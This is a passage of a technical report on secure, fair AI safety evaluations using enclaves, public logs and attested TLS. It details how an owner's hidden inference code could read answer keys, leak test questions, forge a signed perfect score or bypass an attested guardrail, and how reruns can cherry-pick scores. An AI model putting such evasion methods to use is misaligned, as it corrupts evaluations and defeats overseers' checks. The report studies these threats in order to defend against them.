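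2. In each round, the parties exchange one pair of shares, and each uncovers its next value.
3. If one party stops, the other keeps the last value it uncovered.

A cheating party gains only by stopping in round i*. If a fake result equals the true one with probability at least α, the party stops in that round with probability at most 1/(αr), even if it already knows the true result.

The number of possible test sets is practically unlimited, so an evaluation would need the version of the protocol that relies on a short list of possible results. That version takes p² rounds for each possible result. With 401 possible scores and p = 10, it takes 40,100 rounds, or about 33 minutes at 50 milliseconds each, and the risk of unfairness is still of the order of one in ten.

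The time is tolerable, but if the owner stops early, the evaluator has a plausible number and cannot tell whether it is the real score or a fake. For a safety test, that is worse than having no score.

Older methods release the result gradually, so that both sides always need a similar amount of computing to finish recovering it alone. Gordon and Katz criticise these methods because a cheat may have far more computing power than its victim, or may know when the victim would give up.

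### Fair release through a public log

Choudhuri and colleagues get full fairness by adding a public bulletin board, which anyone can read and add to and nobody can erase. It returns a signed proof of each entry with its position in the sequence. The result leaves the computation encrypted, and opening it requires a public act that also lets the other side open it. In the version with enclaves, the protocol runs as follows:

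1. Each party installs the same small program in an enclave on its own machine. The two enclaves attest to each other and agree on a key K, made from one secret share per party.
2. Each party also gives its enclave a random number, ρ_O for the owner and ρ_E for the evaluator. Together these form a release token, ρ = ρ_O ⊕ ρ_E. Both enclaves store f(ρ), where f is a function that nobody can reverse.
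3. The parties run the main computation, which outputs only a ciphertext of the result under K.
4. Each party that has received the ciphertext sends its half of the token to the other.
5. Someone posts ρ on the board within an agreed window and gets the signed proof.
6. Each party gives its own enclave the ciphertext, the token and the proof. The enclave decrypts the result only if the token matches f(ρ) and the proof falls within the window.

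An owner who stops after step 3 has a ciphertext but only half of the token, so neither side can read the score. An owner who waits for the evaluator's half and then stops responding can read the score only by posting the token, and the evaluator can then copy it from the board. The evaluator must therefore watch the board until the window closes. If no token appears by then, neither side has learned anything.

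The protocol needs no clock, and each party's enclave can be small because it handles only the result. Choudhuri and colleagues measured 1.18 seconds to start such an enclave and 0.039 seconds to decrypt. They did the main computation with cryptography alone, so a compromised enclave would break fairness but not secrecy. An evaluation wouldn't have this benefit, because a language model needs far too much computation for that method, which they tested by searching a list of up to 1,000 items. The evaluation enclave would have to compute the score itself and encrypt it under K, so compromising that enclave would also expose the weights and questions.

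Everything now depends on the board. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest Certificate Transparency, with the token hidden in a certificate request. An operator could still remove entries there, but others would notice. Their prototype used Bitcoin's test network and required six consecutive blocks as proof. They estimated that forging one block on the main network would have cost about $28,000 in lost earnings in July 2017, so six would have cost about $168,000. A company with a launch at stake might pay that, so a log with an unforgeable signature seems safer. Gaddam, Kumaresan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Design Fair Protocols in the Multi-Blockchain Setting* that such protocols require every party to be able to read from and write to the board, which rules out a private log that only one side can access.

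### The host's off switch and old copies

Fair release protects a result once it has left the evaluation enclave, but the host can switch the machine off before then. *Fairness Versus Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* distinguishes fairness, which allows a protocol to end with every party aborting, from guaranteed output delivery, which does not. No protocol can be proven to guarantee output when it runs on a single machine controlled by one company.

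An independent host that sees only ciphertext has little reason to abort a run at one moment rather than another. The danger is a host that can guess the result. A model owner who runs the machine may get hints during the test, even if the result is encrypted, because hidden inference code can signal through its timing. The code has no answer key, but it can reveal how uncertain the model is about each answer, which is often a fair guide to the score.

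After an abort, the host may want to restart as if the earlier run had never happened. Real enclaves, unlike those in the model by Pass and colleagues, lose their memory when they stop. A run counter therefore has to be kept in the host's storage, where a rollback attack can restore an old copy. The documentation of the enclave company Fortanix describes a subtler attack on programs with several sealed files, in which the host returns an old copy of one file and a current copy of another. Fortanix suggests tracking all files under one combined hash and using a trusted service that records which version is the latest.

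An evaluator that sends its key directly to each new enclave needs no counter, but the owner can still persuade it to repeat a run. Most evaluators would agree to try again after a reported crash, and even after four crashes they would have no proof that the owner had been choosing which runs to abort.

### What the best of five runs is worth

Suppose a model answers each of the 400 questions correctly with probability one half, independently of the others. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. The best of five such runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, so an owner who publishes only the best can expect to gain about 2.9 points, much as an owner with a veto over five evaluators' scores would.

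| Runs | Expected gain from publishing only the best |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 2.9 points |
| 20 | 4.7 points |

The effect on the chance of passing is larger. If the model needs 212 correct answers to pass, it has about a one-in-eight chance of passing in a single run and nearly an even chance of passing at least once in five runs. In a test for a dangerous ability, the owner would keep the lowest score instead, which would lower the result by the same 2.9 points.

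These figures describe a model that guesses on every question. If its results on 300 of the questions are the same in every run and it guesses on the other 100, the standard deviation and the gain both halve. The gain could be larger with five different versions of a model, because their scores would differ through ability as well as luck.

Each of the five reports would carry a valid signature over the right model, questions and policy, so checking one report can't reveal the other four.

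### Testing the remedies

The most useful remedy is to log each run before it starts. At start-up the enclave generates a random number and refuses to decrypt anything until it receives the log's signed proof of an entry containing this number and the hashes of the model, the test set and the policy. A restarted enclave generates a new number and needs a new entry. The host can restore old files, but it can't remove entries from the log. Anyone can then see, for example, that five runs were started but only one score was published. This works only if the log's operator signs honestly and somebody reads the log.

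Counting runs inside the enclave is difficult even with a log, because a signed proof shows that an entry exists but not that it is the only one. A host could therefore present the fifth entry as though it were the first. Instead, the evaluator can read the log itself and release its key only if the number of entries is still within the limit. An automated key service can do this too if it fetches the log directly and not through the host.

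The parties need to agree how to interpret a log entry that has no result. They can require every started run to have a published outcome, with "no result by the deadline" as one possible outcome. If only the first run counts, the owner can't gain by running the test five times and keeping the best score, but an accidental power cut uses up the test. Allowing one restart would be more forgiving, but an owner who could predict the score perfectly would use it to discard every below-average first run, gaining about one point on the coin-flip test. The rule also needs to specify who is blamed for a missing result, because counting it against the owner gives a hostile evaluator or host a reason to cause one.

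The parties can also have the enclave post its encrypted result to the log, where it can be decrypted only under the fair-release rule. This prevents anyone from suppressing a result that has reached the log, even if the host delivers the ciphertext to the owner and pretends to lose the evaluator's copy. It doesn't help if the host stops the run earlier, so it works best together with the start entry, which at least shows that a run began with no matching result.

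If both parties contribute to a fixed random seed and commit to it beforehand, repeated runs of the same model should give nearly the same answers, so there is little to gain from choosing among them. Hidden inference code could ignore the seed and draw its randomness elsewhere, so the sandbox has to block other sources, including precise clocks.

Several blockchain protocols make a party that aborts forfeit a deposit, but Choudhuri and colleagues doubt that anyone can set the right amount when a cheat places a very high value on being the only one to know the result. Suppose a bad score would cost the owner $20 million in delayed sales, so the deposit would have to exceed $20 million. If one run in fifty crashes innocently, an honest owner who forfeits the deposit at every crash would lose more than $400,000 per test on average, and few would sign up. Groce and Katz, in *Fair Computation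 with Rational Players*, examine parties who follow their interests instead of cheating no matter what. They observe that an earlier impossibility result concerned parties with no incentive to compute the function even if fairness were guaranteed. An owner who expects a poor score is in much the same position, so it needs a deposit, a law or a customer's demand to give it a reason to finish.

An arbiter can stand by until something goes wrong, then order a new run on a different host with the same policy, committed model and test set. If the owner then refuses to release its key again, the refusal shows that the owner is blocking the result. The arbiter must not order a new run when a valid report already exists. Otherwise, a side that dislikes the score could get a second run by complaining, and would gain 1.4 points if the better score stood.

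### What an arbiter can decide without seeing either secret

The commitments, signed reports and log are enough to settle many disputes while the weights and the 400 questions stay encrypted.

| Complaint | What the arbiter examines | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Someone altered the score | The chip's signature over the result and the hashes | Whether the score is genuine, if the chip's key is safe |
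| The owner swapped the model | The model's hash in the report and in the signed agreement | Whether it is the agreed file, but not whether customers get the same model |
| There were earlier runs | The start entries in the log | How many runs began, if the enclave refuses to work without an entry |
| One side never sent its key | The encrypted key messages, if both sides must log them | Who missed the deadline |
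| The crash was deliberate | The enclave's signed status, if there is one | Where the failure happened, but not why |
| Somebody copied the questions | Nothing in these records | Nothing |

Complaints about wrong answers in the key are different again, because somebody has to read the disputed item.

If the release gate is still running after a crash, it can sign a "run failed" message naming the component that stopped, either the model server or the grader. A model server failure points to the owner's code, and a grader failure points to the evaluator's. Complete silence points to the host or its network. The arbiter can't tell whether any of these failures was deliberate, but it doesn't need to if the parties agree beforehand that whoever controls the failed component bears the consequences. If an independent host goes silent, the parties lose little more than the time needed for another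 run elsewhere. If the owner is the host, the arbiter should treat silence as the owner's abort.

A party could post a junk key message to the log on time, and the arbiter, who can't decrypt it, would see only that the party met the deadline. The enclave therefore also has to sign a report that the message failed to decrypt.

The evaluator has the weakest position when it suspects that its questions have leaked. Reading memory leaves no log entry, and the signed score remains correct. The arbiter could order the owner to run the same committed model on new questions of the same difficulty, but a model that has not yet trained on the stolen questions would score the same on both sets, so the evaluator could look for a difference only in the owner's next model.

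## What machine-checked analysis shows about attested channels

Commitments, logs and arbiters help only if the evaluator's key reaches the enclave whose report the evaluator checked. Researchers can test this step with software that analyzes a model of the protocol and either proves a given property or finds an attack. In 2025 and 2026 they found attacks on several published designs and on software that companies were already using, including a system at Meta that a security firm had reviewed at length.

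### How the tools work

This method is called symbolic analysis, and ProVerif and Tamarin are its best-known tools. The user describes what each participant sends, which values are secret and which property should hold. The tool adds an attacker who controls the whole network and can read, drop, change or reorder any message and start new sessions. It assumes perfect cryptography, so encryption follows a single rule:

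Dec(k, Enc(k, x)) = x

An attacker without k learns nothing about x. *Oblivious Digital Tokens* (2025) explains that Tamarin produces either a proof, which holds for any number of participants, or a counter-example, which is an attack. Researchers have used Tamarin on 5G phone authentication, the EMV payment card standard and TLS 1.3, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. No tool can settle every protocol when the number of sessions is unlimited. A search may run forever unless the user guides it, and ProVerif sometimes reports an attack that couldn't happen.

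Three kinds of property matter for an evaluation:

- Secrecy: in no run does the attacker obtain the key K_T that opens the 400 questions.
- Agreement: whenever the evaluator accepts a report with certain values, an enclave really issued a report with those values. A stricter version requires a separate enclave run for each acceptance, which rules out replays.
- Equivalence: the attacker can't tell two versions of a run apart, for example runs with different test sets.

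A proof covers only what the formal model includes. *Confidential Serverless Computing* (2025) uses Tamarin to show that attested results come from the correct program and validated inputs, but it treats outside services as a black box and assumes a secure channel for one key exchange. Symbolic models usually leave out timing and message length, so they miss side channels.

Symbolic proofs also make the strong assumption that cryptography is perfect. Computational proofs, mostly written by hand, instead consider an attacker with limited computing power. *LURK-T* (2025), a design for protecting TLS keys, includes both kinds of proof because no theorem turns a symbolic result about TLS into a computational one.

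### Three ways to combine attestation with TLS

A normal TLS 1.3 connection starts with a handshake:

1. The client sends a random number and a value gˣ, keeping x secret.
2. The server replies with gʸ. Both sides can now compute the shared secret gˣʸ, which nobody else can derive from the two messages.
3. The server sends its certificate and signs the transcript, meaning all the messages so far, with the matching private key.
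4. Each side sends a "Finished" message, a check on the transcript. Both then derive the application key, which encrypts the actual data, from gˣʸ and the transcript up to the server's Finished message.

A TLS certificate shows that a public key belongs to a name, such as a cloud company's web address, but does not identify the software running there. An attestation report identifies the software but not who runs the machine. Attested TLS combines the two, and designs differ mainly in when the chip signs the report.

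In RA-TLS, the chip signs the attestation report before the handshake. The enclave creates a signing key pair (pk_S, sk_S) at start-up, obtains A = Attest(H(pk_S)) and puts A into a certificate that it signs itself. During the handshake it sends this certificate and signs the transcript with sk_S. The client checks the report and confirms it contains the hash of pk_S. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues developed this method at Intel for SGX in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). It needs no change to TLS, and they built prototypes for three widely used TLS libraries. However, the client cannot supply a nonce before the chip signs.

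Other designs attest during the handshake, such as the IETF draft *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security* (Howard, Mihalcea and colleagues, 2025). The client adds a nonce n to its first message. The enclave obtains A = Attest(n, H(pk_S)), sends A with its certificate, and signs the transcript with sk_S as before.

The enclave can also attest after an ordinary handshake with an ordinary certificate. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) describes a flow in which the client sends a fresh value c over the new connection. Both sides derive a value e from the connection's secrets using a standard TLS function called an exporter. The enclave obtains the report A = Attest(c, e) and returns it with a further signature and check. The client compares the e in the report with its own.

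### Which properties held

Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, has led most of the formal work on these designs. *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS Protocols* (Sardar, 2025) models a version of RA-TLS and the IETF's handshake draft in ProVerif. The modelled attacker can steal keys, including a chip's attestation key, as the 2018 Foreshadow attack on Intel SGX did. Most of the security goals list key thefts and weak algorithms under which they may fail, but the goals that tie the attestation report to the connection have no such exceptions. Sardar then tested five repairs to the handshake draft and found the last, which adds a new exporter, to be the strongest.

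| Goal | RA-TLS | Handshake draft | Strongest repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has altered the report | Held | Held | Held |
| The report is fresh | Failed | Held | Held |
| The attacker doesn't know the key that encrypts the client's data | Held | Held | Held |
| The client has reached the intended server | Failed | Failed | Held |
| The report belongs to this connection's shared secret and handshake key | Failed | Failed | Held |
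| The report belongs to this connection's application key | Failed | Failed | Failed |

The third row is only partly reassuring because its goal doesn't cover cases where the attestation key or sk_S has been stolen. The failures further down show what an attacker can do with a stolen key.

### Reaching the wrong machine

Both original designs fail to identify the server because they use the attestation report instead of an ordinary certificate, and every machine that runs the same image has the same measurement. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) concludes that an attacker can redirect a connection to any enclave in the world running the same software, which it calls a diversion attack, and that a single compromised enclave could endanger all such connections.

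If the connection ends in another sound enclave, the evaluator loses little. But an attacker who buys a server and extracts its attestation key can sign a report showing m*, the approved measurement, backed by a genuine certificate from the manufacturer. This works even if the cloud company hosting the evaluation has protected its own machines perfectly. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn't* reports that the TEE.Fail researchers extracted such keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP machines with a $1,000 device attached to the memory bus.

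The usual remedy is to check an ordinary certificate as well as the report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) goes further and proves that the machine belongs to a particular organisation, which helps if physical attacks are infeasible there. But when the model owner is also the host, the certificate shows only that the machine belongs to the company the evaluator distrusts. Relying on identity also brings back some trust in the cloud provider, which Sardar describes as the only source of information about a machine's location.

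### A relay attack on the 400 questions

A relay attack can succeed even when every chip is intact. Suppose a bug in the harness writes sk_S to an error log, and a network attacker obtains the key. An engineer at the evaluator connects using the handshake draft.

1. Her computer sends gˣ and the nonce n_E. The attacker intercepts the message.
2. The attacker opens a separate connection to the real enclave and passes on n_E.
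3. The enclave returns a genuine report covering n_E and H(pk_S).
4. The attacker sends the engineer this report, its own value gᵃ, and a signature over their handshake made with sk_S.
5. Her software finds a valid chip signature, the measurement m*, the right nonce, and a handshake signature that matches the key in the report. It accepts the connection.
6. She sends the 400 questions, encrypted with a key derived from gˣᵃ. The attacker can compute the same key and reads them.

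The evaluation protocol puts the enclave's public key into the attestation report so that an attacker can't substitute their own. The attack shows that this is not enough once somebody has the enclave's private key.

The missing link is between the report and the connection. Sardar expresses it as a correlation property, which for a report A and connection keys k and k′ reads:

Client(A, k) ∧ Server(A, k′) ⇒ k = k′

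If the engineer and the enclave use the same report, they must also share the same connection key. In the attack they don't, because the attacker shares one key with the engineer and a different key with the enclave.

Attesting after the handshake prevents this. The chip signs the value e that the enclave derived from its connection with the attacker. The engineer's computer derives a different e, detects the mismatch and stops before sending any questions. The attacker can forge a handshake signature with sk_S but can't choose which value the enclave's software passes to the chip.

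A report sent during the handshake can't give the same protection. To cover the application key, it would have to contain a value that depends on the report itself, because that key depends on the transcript up to the server's Finished message, which includes the report. The report can cover the handshake key, but Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, argues that this is too weak, both because the client hasn't authenticated the server when that key comes into use and because a different key encrypts the client's secrets. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, report that ProVerif found all seven handshake bindings they tried insecure. These bindings used nonces, the enclave's public key and an early exporter value, alone or in combination.

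The evaluation protocol has some extra protection because the evaluator encrypts K_T under a public key in the report before sending it. An attacker who relays the connection without the matching private key gets only ciphertext. But anyone who steals the private key can record the message and decrypt it without a relay. The evaluator can guard against this by sending the encrypted message over a connection whose exported value also appears in the report. The attacker would then have to steal that connection's keys as well, although no binding helps if the attacker can read all of the enclave's memory.

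### How serious the flaws are

The attack requires a stolen key, and researchers disagree about how hard that key is to steal. *TEE Anchor* assumes that a leak requires physical access. Sardar and colleagues reply that a software bug could expose the key, that another program might have supplied it at start-up, or that the enclave might have generated it from poor random numbers. They point to a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, whose random-number instruction could return insufficiently random values while reporting success. The chip would still sign a report containing a weak key. They acknowledge that the AMD flaw doesn't show that anyone has broken a particular product. Since an evaluation enclave also runs code that one side may not have read, a leak through software seems at least as plausible as one through a hardware probe.

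The findings have already affected products. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* rates the relay flaw in Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing, at 7.5 out of 10 for severity. The flaw affected versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both AMD and Intel chips. Sardar and colleagues reported it to the vendor in October 2025, more than five months before the entry appeared. Edgeless Systems, which makes the Contrast software for confidential containers, published an advisory about relay attacks in July 2026. In September, Privasys, another vendor, moved two of its libraries to attestation after the handshake.

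Meta's system shows that even an extensive code review can miss a relay flaw. The system first put only the client's TLS nonce into the report, a design Sardar lists as vulnerable, and the security firm Trail of Bits did not catch the flaw in its review. Meta's specification now covers a nonce and the server's public key, but Sardar and colleagues still consider it vulnerable.

A formal proof can miss implementation errors that a code review would catch. An August 2026 advisory for Cocos AI concerned software that could accept AMD reports in which the field for the nonce and key was empty or missing. In a protocol model, the client always checks this field, so analyzing the model would not have revealed the fault.

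In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, accepts the findings but argues that the researchers broke one way of building the protocol, not the hardware or remote attestation itself. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't help an evaluator whose software uses the broken version. Sardar and colleagues call attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing, partly because its flaws have higher severity scores than attacks on the chips. That comparison proves little because TEE.Fail, a physical attack, has no severity score.

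The case against the handshake designs is strong. The papers passed peer review at two conferences, vendors have confirmed the flaws, and Sardar and colleagues say that other IETF participants have reproduced the results with their own models. There is less evidence for attestation after the handshake. Sardar helped write the main draft for this approach and knows of no attacks on it, but in 2026 still described the draft's formal analysis as under way. Opinions can also change quickly, since as recently as 2024 Sardar favoured attestation during the handshake, describing it in a conference abstract as both fast and highly secure.

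### The report behind the channel

The analyses of attested TLS assume that the chip produces correct claims about itself and that the client already has the right reference values and the manufacturer's keys. They don't cover software that changes after the chip has measured it, as in the earlier remote login example.

Sardar's *Formal Specification and Verification of Architecturally-defined Attestation Mechanisms* examines how Intel TDX and Arm's equivalent, CCA, produce the attestation report. Earlier work had modelled only the attestation protocol. When the model also included the initialisation phase, in which the platform prepares for attestation, the integrity, freshness and secrecy properties all failed for the trusted computing base that Intel claims. Anyone who relies on a TDX report therefore has to trust more components than Intel lists. Other researchers, including a team at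 Intel, have used the models in further work.

Together, the TLS and TDX analyses don't prove the security of the whole path from chip to client. The TLS analyses assume that the claims are sound, and the TDX analysis found that their soundness depends on additional trust. A well-bound channel therefore doesn't protect an evaluator from any weaknesses in the report it carries.

### The IETF's unfinished standard

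The charter of the IETF's working group on attested TLS, Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (SEAT), calls for the group to work with researchers on formal analysis while it writes the specification. Sardar believes it is the first IETF group with such a clause. The group must support attestation by either side or both, with a fresh report for each connection, and may not change TLS's existing messages or how TLS derives its keys. This appears to rule out the strongest of Sardar's five repairs, which changes a handshake message and adds a new exporter.

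By late September 2026 the group had adopted only a document on security goals and use cases. The IETF's list of SEAT drafts also included seven related drafts by individual participants, among them updated versions of the two main competing proposals, one for attestation during the handshake and one for attestation afterwards. In July, its authors had withdrawn the older handshake draft that Sardar had analysed.

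*SEAT Use Cases* (2026) includes confidential data collaboration, which is close to what an evaluation needs. Until there is a standard, an evaluator has to check which design a vendor uses and what the chip signs.

### What a verified evaluation would need

None of these analyses covers a complete two-sided evaluation, with two secret inputs, reports from both the processor and the GPU, and a rule for releasing the result. The attested TLS models include only one client checking one server. According to an IETF draft on workload attestation, a report tied to a TLS connection doesn't cover machines behind the point where TLS ends. If the evaluator's connection stops at a gateway and a large model runs on several servers behind it, the report covers only the gateway.

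A proof for the whole protocol would need at least the following properties.

| Property | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Both parties' keys reach the same enclave run | The host connects the owner to one enclave and the evaluator to another, with different partners |
| The processor's report, the GPU's report and the encrypted link between them belong together | The host shows a genuine GPU's report while the weights go to an unprotected GPU |
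| An accepted result comes from the model, test set and policy that both parties signed | Somebody presents one model's score as another's |
| Each accepted result has its own run, and the number of runs stays within the limit | The owner reruns the test until the score is good |
| Neither side learns more than the policy allows | A status message or hash reveals part of a secret |
| Nothing leaves after the permitted release | A clean-up script sends out the questions |
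| If one party can open the result, the other can too | The owner reads a bad score and withholds it |

In the notation of the earlier protocol, the evaluator's version of the third property would be:

Accept_E(R, h_W, t, h_P, n_E) ⇒ Run(m*, R, h_W, t, h_P, n_E) ∧ Sign_O(h_W, t, h_P)

If the evaluator accepts the result R, then an enclave with the approved measurement computed R from the committed model and test set under the agreed policy, and the owner signed the same three hashes. The owner needs a matching guarantee.

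The fifth property is harder to check, because a score depends on both secrets. A simple secrecy check would miss the guessing attack described earlier, so it would pass an enclave that published an unsalted hash of the score. An equivalence check would catch this, because the attacker could distinguish a run that scored 287 from one that scored 288. For the questions, the tool would have to prove the release condition given earlier, that test sets with the same permitted results look identical to the owner and the host together. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) notes that Tamarin can check equivalences as well as ordinary properties of runs, though equivalence proofs tend to be much harder.

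The formal model must also cover dishonest participants, with one version in which the owner colludes with the host and another in which the evaluator does. Each version should include an attacker who has stolen the attestation key of an unrelated chip. An attacker who controls the network can always block messages, so fairness has to take the conditional form in the table and can't guarantee that a result will arrive.

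Even this proof would treat the model server and the grader as black boxes. It could show that the score of 287 came from the approved harness, but not that the harness graded the answers correctly or that the model's wording didn't hide a copied question. Assurance on those two points depends on the code reviews and output limits described earlier.

The work could start from the ProVerif files that Sardar and colleagues have published under an open licence. Changing one parameter in them is enough to test a different binding. A first extension could add a second client with its own secret and check that both clients reach the same enclave, before anyone models the GPU or the release rule.

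## Experiments on separating the model server from the test harness

A protocol proof assumes that the model server and the grader exchange only the agreed messages. In a running enclave, they are two programs on one computer, and something other than memory encryption has to keep them separate.

If the owner's inference code and the evaluator's grading code both run with administrator rights in one confidential virtual machine, the inference code could read the answer key from the grader's memory and get all 400 questions right. It could also change the count of correct answers just before the release gate sends it. The grading code could read the weights. Either program could write what it found to disk, encrypted with its own key, for its author to collect after the enclave shuts down.

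### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer can run someone else's program on private data and be sure that the program doesn't leak it. The program may also do its job badly, but that produces wrong outputs the customer can notice, while a leak usually leaves no evidence. In an evaluation, both sides are in the customer's position, because the model owner's code handles the evaluator's questions and the evaluator's code handles the model's answers.

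Lampson listed ways in which a program could leak, and each has a counterpart in an evaluation.

| Lampson's example | The same leak in an evaluation |
|---|---|
| The program remembers data until its owner next calls it | The inference code stores the questions and repeats them in a later run |
| It writes a permanent or temporary file that its owner can find | It saves the questions on the host's disk |
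| It sends a message to another program | It passes the questions to a logging service |
| It hides data in the customer's bill | It uses extra computing time, which appears on the invoice |
| It opens and closes a shared file, and another program tests whether the file is locked | The inference code and the grader exchange bits that neither side approved |
| It varies its load on the machine | The host watches the processors and decodes the pattern |

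Only the last row describes what Lampson called a covert channel. To block the leaks, he proposed that a confined program keep no memory between calls, and that any program it calls be trusted or confined too. The caller should also set everything the program could otherwise vary, such as the size of the bill, and the operating system should enforce those choices, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding fake disk activity. He expected this to be inefficient, and suggested that a customer willing to accept some leakage should instead limit how much information a covert channel can carry.

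In a 1975 reply, Steven Lipner concluded that an operating system can close the other channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seems to carry an unreasonable performance penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. One idea was to give each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity. Lipner doubted that this would work because users also have a sense of time outside the system, and the same is true of an evaluation's host, which has its own clock.

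### Ryoan and Chiron

Ryoan, a system from 2016, confines secret programs inside SGX enclaves. A company keeps its program secret, a customer keeps their data secret, and both need to trust only the public sandbox that runs the program. *Chiron* (Hunt, Song and colleagues, 2018) explains that the sandbox builds on Native Client, Google's tool for running untrusted machine code. A compiler restricts what the program can do, and the sandbox checks the finished binary before loading it, much as DEFLECTION does.

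Ryoan can also connect several programs in a fixed order. Data can flow only along the agreed connections, each program may send one message per request, and the sandbox resets every program after each request. For the 400 questions, the order would be inference code, then grader, then release gate. The reset applies Lampson's rule against memory and serves the same purpose as the evaluator's engineer's request for a fresh process for each question.

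Resetting the server by reloading 140 gigabytes of weights after every question, at five gigabytes a second, would add just over three hours of loading in total. Keeping the weights in read-only memory and clearing everything else would be quicker.

The sandbox also slows programs down. Hunt and colleagues cite slowdowns of up to 43% for Native Client on a standard set of processor benchmarks. Ryoan's performance figures, like Chiron's, come partly from a model, because no processor on sale had all the SGX instructions the designs needed.

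Chiron adapts Ryoan for training a model. A cloud company has secret code that designs models, and a customer has secret training data. The process runs as follows:

1. The company loads its code into the sandbox, where it may still use the network to fetch its latest settings.
2. When the code asks for the customer's data, the enclave cuts off its access to the network and the disk.
3. The code studies the data and describes a suitable model to a public machine learning library, which runs in the same enclave but outside the sandbox.
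4. The library turns the description into fast training code, and the company's code feeds it the data in batches.
5. The enclave encrypts the trained model with the customer's key and stops running the company's code.

The third and fourth steps would also suit an evaluation. The hidden forward pass would specify the computation, and a public library would do the arithmetic at full speed.

Chiron spreads training over several enclaves, which regularly exchange updates through a central one. The company's code could signal to the host by changing when these messages leave, so a separate part of the program sends messages of fixed size at fixed intervals. In a test with eight enclaves on 50,000 small images, the model classified 88.3% of test images correctly when the enclaves exchanged updates whenever they were ready. With fixed intervals, accuracy fell to 86.7% at three exchanges per training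 step and to 81.1% at one. In an evaluation, fixed intervals would delay the model's answers but not change them.

Apart from the fixed intervals, Chiron slowed training on the small images by 4% to 20%. The slowdown on a larger set of 250,000 images is unclear, because the paper gives it as 16% in the text but lists 38.85 hours with Chiron and 39.83 hours without it in a table. Classifying images with the trained model took less than 1% longer with Chiron.

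Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the company's code could still leak dozens of bits, for example through the number of training rounds or by failing to finish. Dozens of bits are enough to confirm a few suspected questions. Chiron also couldn't use GPUs, because none offered enclaves at the time. Its largest model had six million parameters, less than one ten-thousandth of the 70 billion in the earlier code review example.

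### Sandboxed programs in one virtual machine

In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) moved the idea to a confidential virtual machine on an AMD processor. Each party compiles its program to WebAssembly, a format in which a program can reach only the memory and functions that the runtime grants it.

The parties first agree on a manifest that lists the programs, the permitted connections between them and who may collect each output. A public program called the attestation agent locks the manifest and signs it with a key that the chip's report covers. It then checks each uploaded program and discards any that requests functions the manifest doesn't grant. In the running example, only the release gate would have permission to write output.

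Thijsman and colleagues measured the cost of the WebAssembly sandbox and the memory encryption together on four kinds of work.

| Work | Cost compared with an ordinary program in an ordinary virtual machine |
|---|---|
| Multiplying a matrix by a vector | 6% more time |
| Classifying an image of a handwritten digit 5,000 times | 14% more time |
| Reading a whole database table in order | About 1.5 times as long |
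| Adding or looking up database entries | About twice as long |

Most of the database slowdown came from the sandbox, which is slow at random memory access. Reading random locations in data too large for the processor's cache took about 13 times as long in WebAssembly. Language models mostly read their weights in order, so the matrix result is probably a better guide to how much they would slow down. However, WebAssembly forbids some shortcuts in floating-point arithmetic. An unsandboxed program that used them classified the digits in 1.49 seconds inside a confidential virtual machine, compared with 2.75 seconds for the sandboxed version. All these tests ran only on CPUs.

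The sandbox controls which connections exist but not what travels over them. Thijsman and colleagues acknowledge that hidden code could therefore leak information through a permitted output or through processing delays. They suggest placing a filter program before the output, which is the role of the release gate. The prototype also doesn't verify who uploaded a program or encrypt connections to the outside, both of which an evaluation needs.

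They argue that some existing products lack this internal separation. By their account, Cocos AI's platform lists the programs and datasets in a run but doesn't isolate the programs from each other. They have applied for a patent on their own design, so an evaluator should ask the vendor whether such comparisons are accurate.

### What a weak sandbox costs

Attested guardrails raise the same problem, because public code that the chip has measured must control a hidden program. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who offers an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. The developer claims that a guardrail, or safety filter, checks everything the agent does, but wants to keep the agent's instructions secret.

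Jin and colleagues put the guardrail in a public wrapper program inside an Amazon Nitro enclave. The chip measures the wrapper before the developer loads the secret agent. The agent can reach a language model only through the wrapper, which filters the traffic. The enclave signs a report covering the wrapper's measurement and the response, so a user can check that the response came from the approved wrapper.

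The team altered the guardrail's code in 10 trials, the signed report in 100 and the response in 100, and the user's check detected every change. All these attacks came from outside the enclave. The team didn't test an attack by the hidden agent, although they list as a limitation that an agent could bypass the guardrail by running commands inside the enclave.

Besides skipping the filter, such an agent could obtain a signed report on any response. The enclave contains a small server that accepts data and returns a signed report covering it, and a hidden program with access to that server could submit false results. In the running example, the owner's inference code could obtain a genuine signature on "400 out of 400", with the correct measurement and hashes. Neither the evaluator nor an arbiter could tell this report from an honest one. A sandbox for hidden code therefore has to block access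 to the chip's signing function as well as the network and the disk, so that only the release gate can request a report.

Jin and colleagues suggest accepting only prompts from the developer and nothing the enclave could execute. The equivalent in an evaluation is the generic loader.

Running in the enclave made responses and checks 25% to 38% slower, and each signed report took about 0.1 seconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour instead of $0.0104, or 18.5 times as much, mainly because everything has to fit in the enclave's memory. The extra cost of about 18 cents an hour hardly matters for a single evaluation.

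A valid report also doesn't show how well the guardrail works. In the team's test, the content filter caught only 54% of unsafe messages, and a developer can keep testing against a public filter until harmful responses pass. A model owner could do the same with a public grader that looks for certain phrases, so the evaluator should keep the grading rules in its encrypted data.

### Privilege layers and nested enclaves

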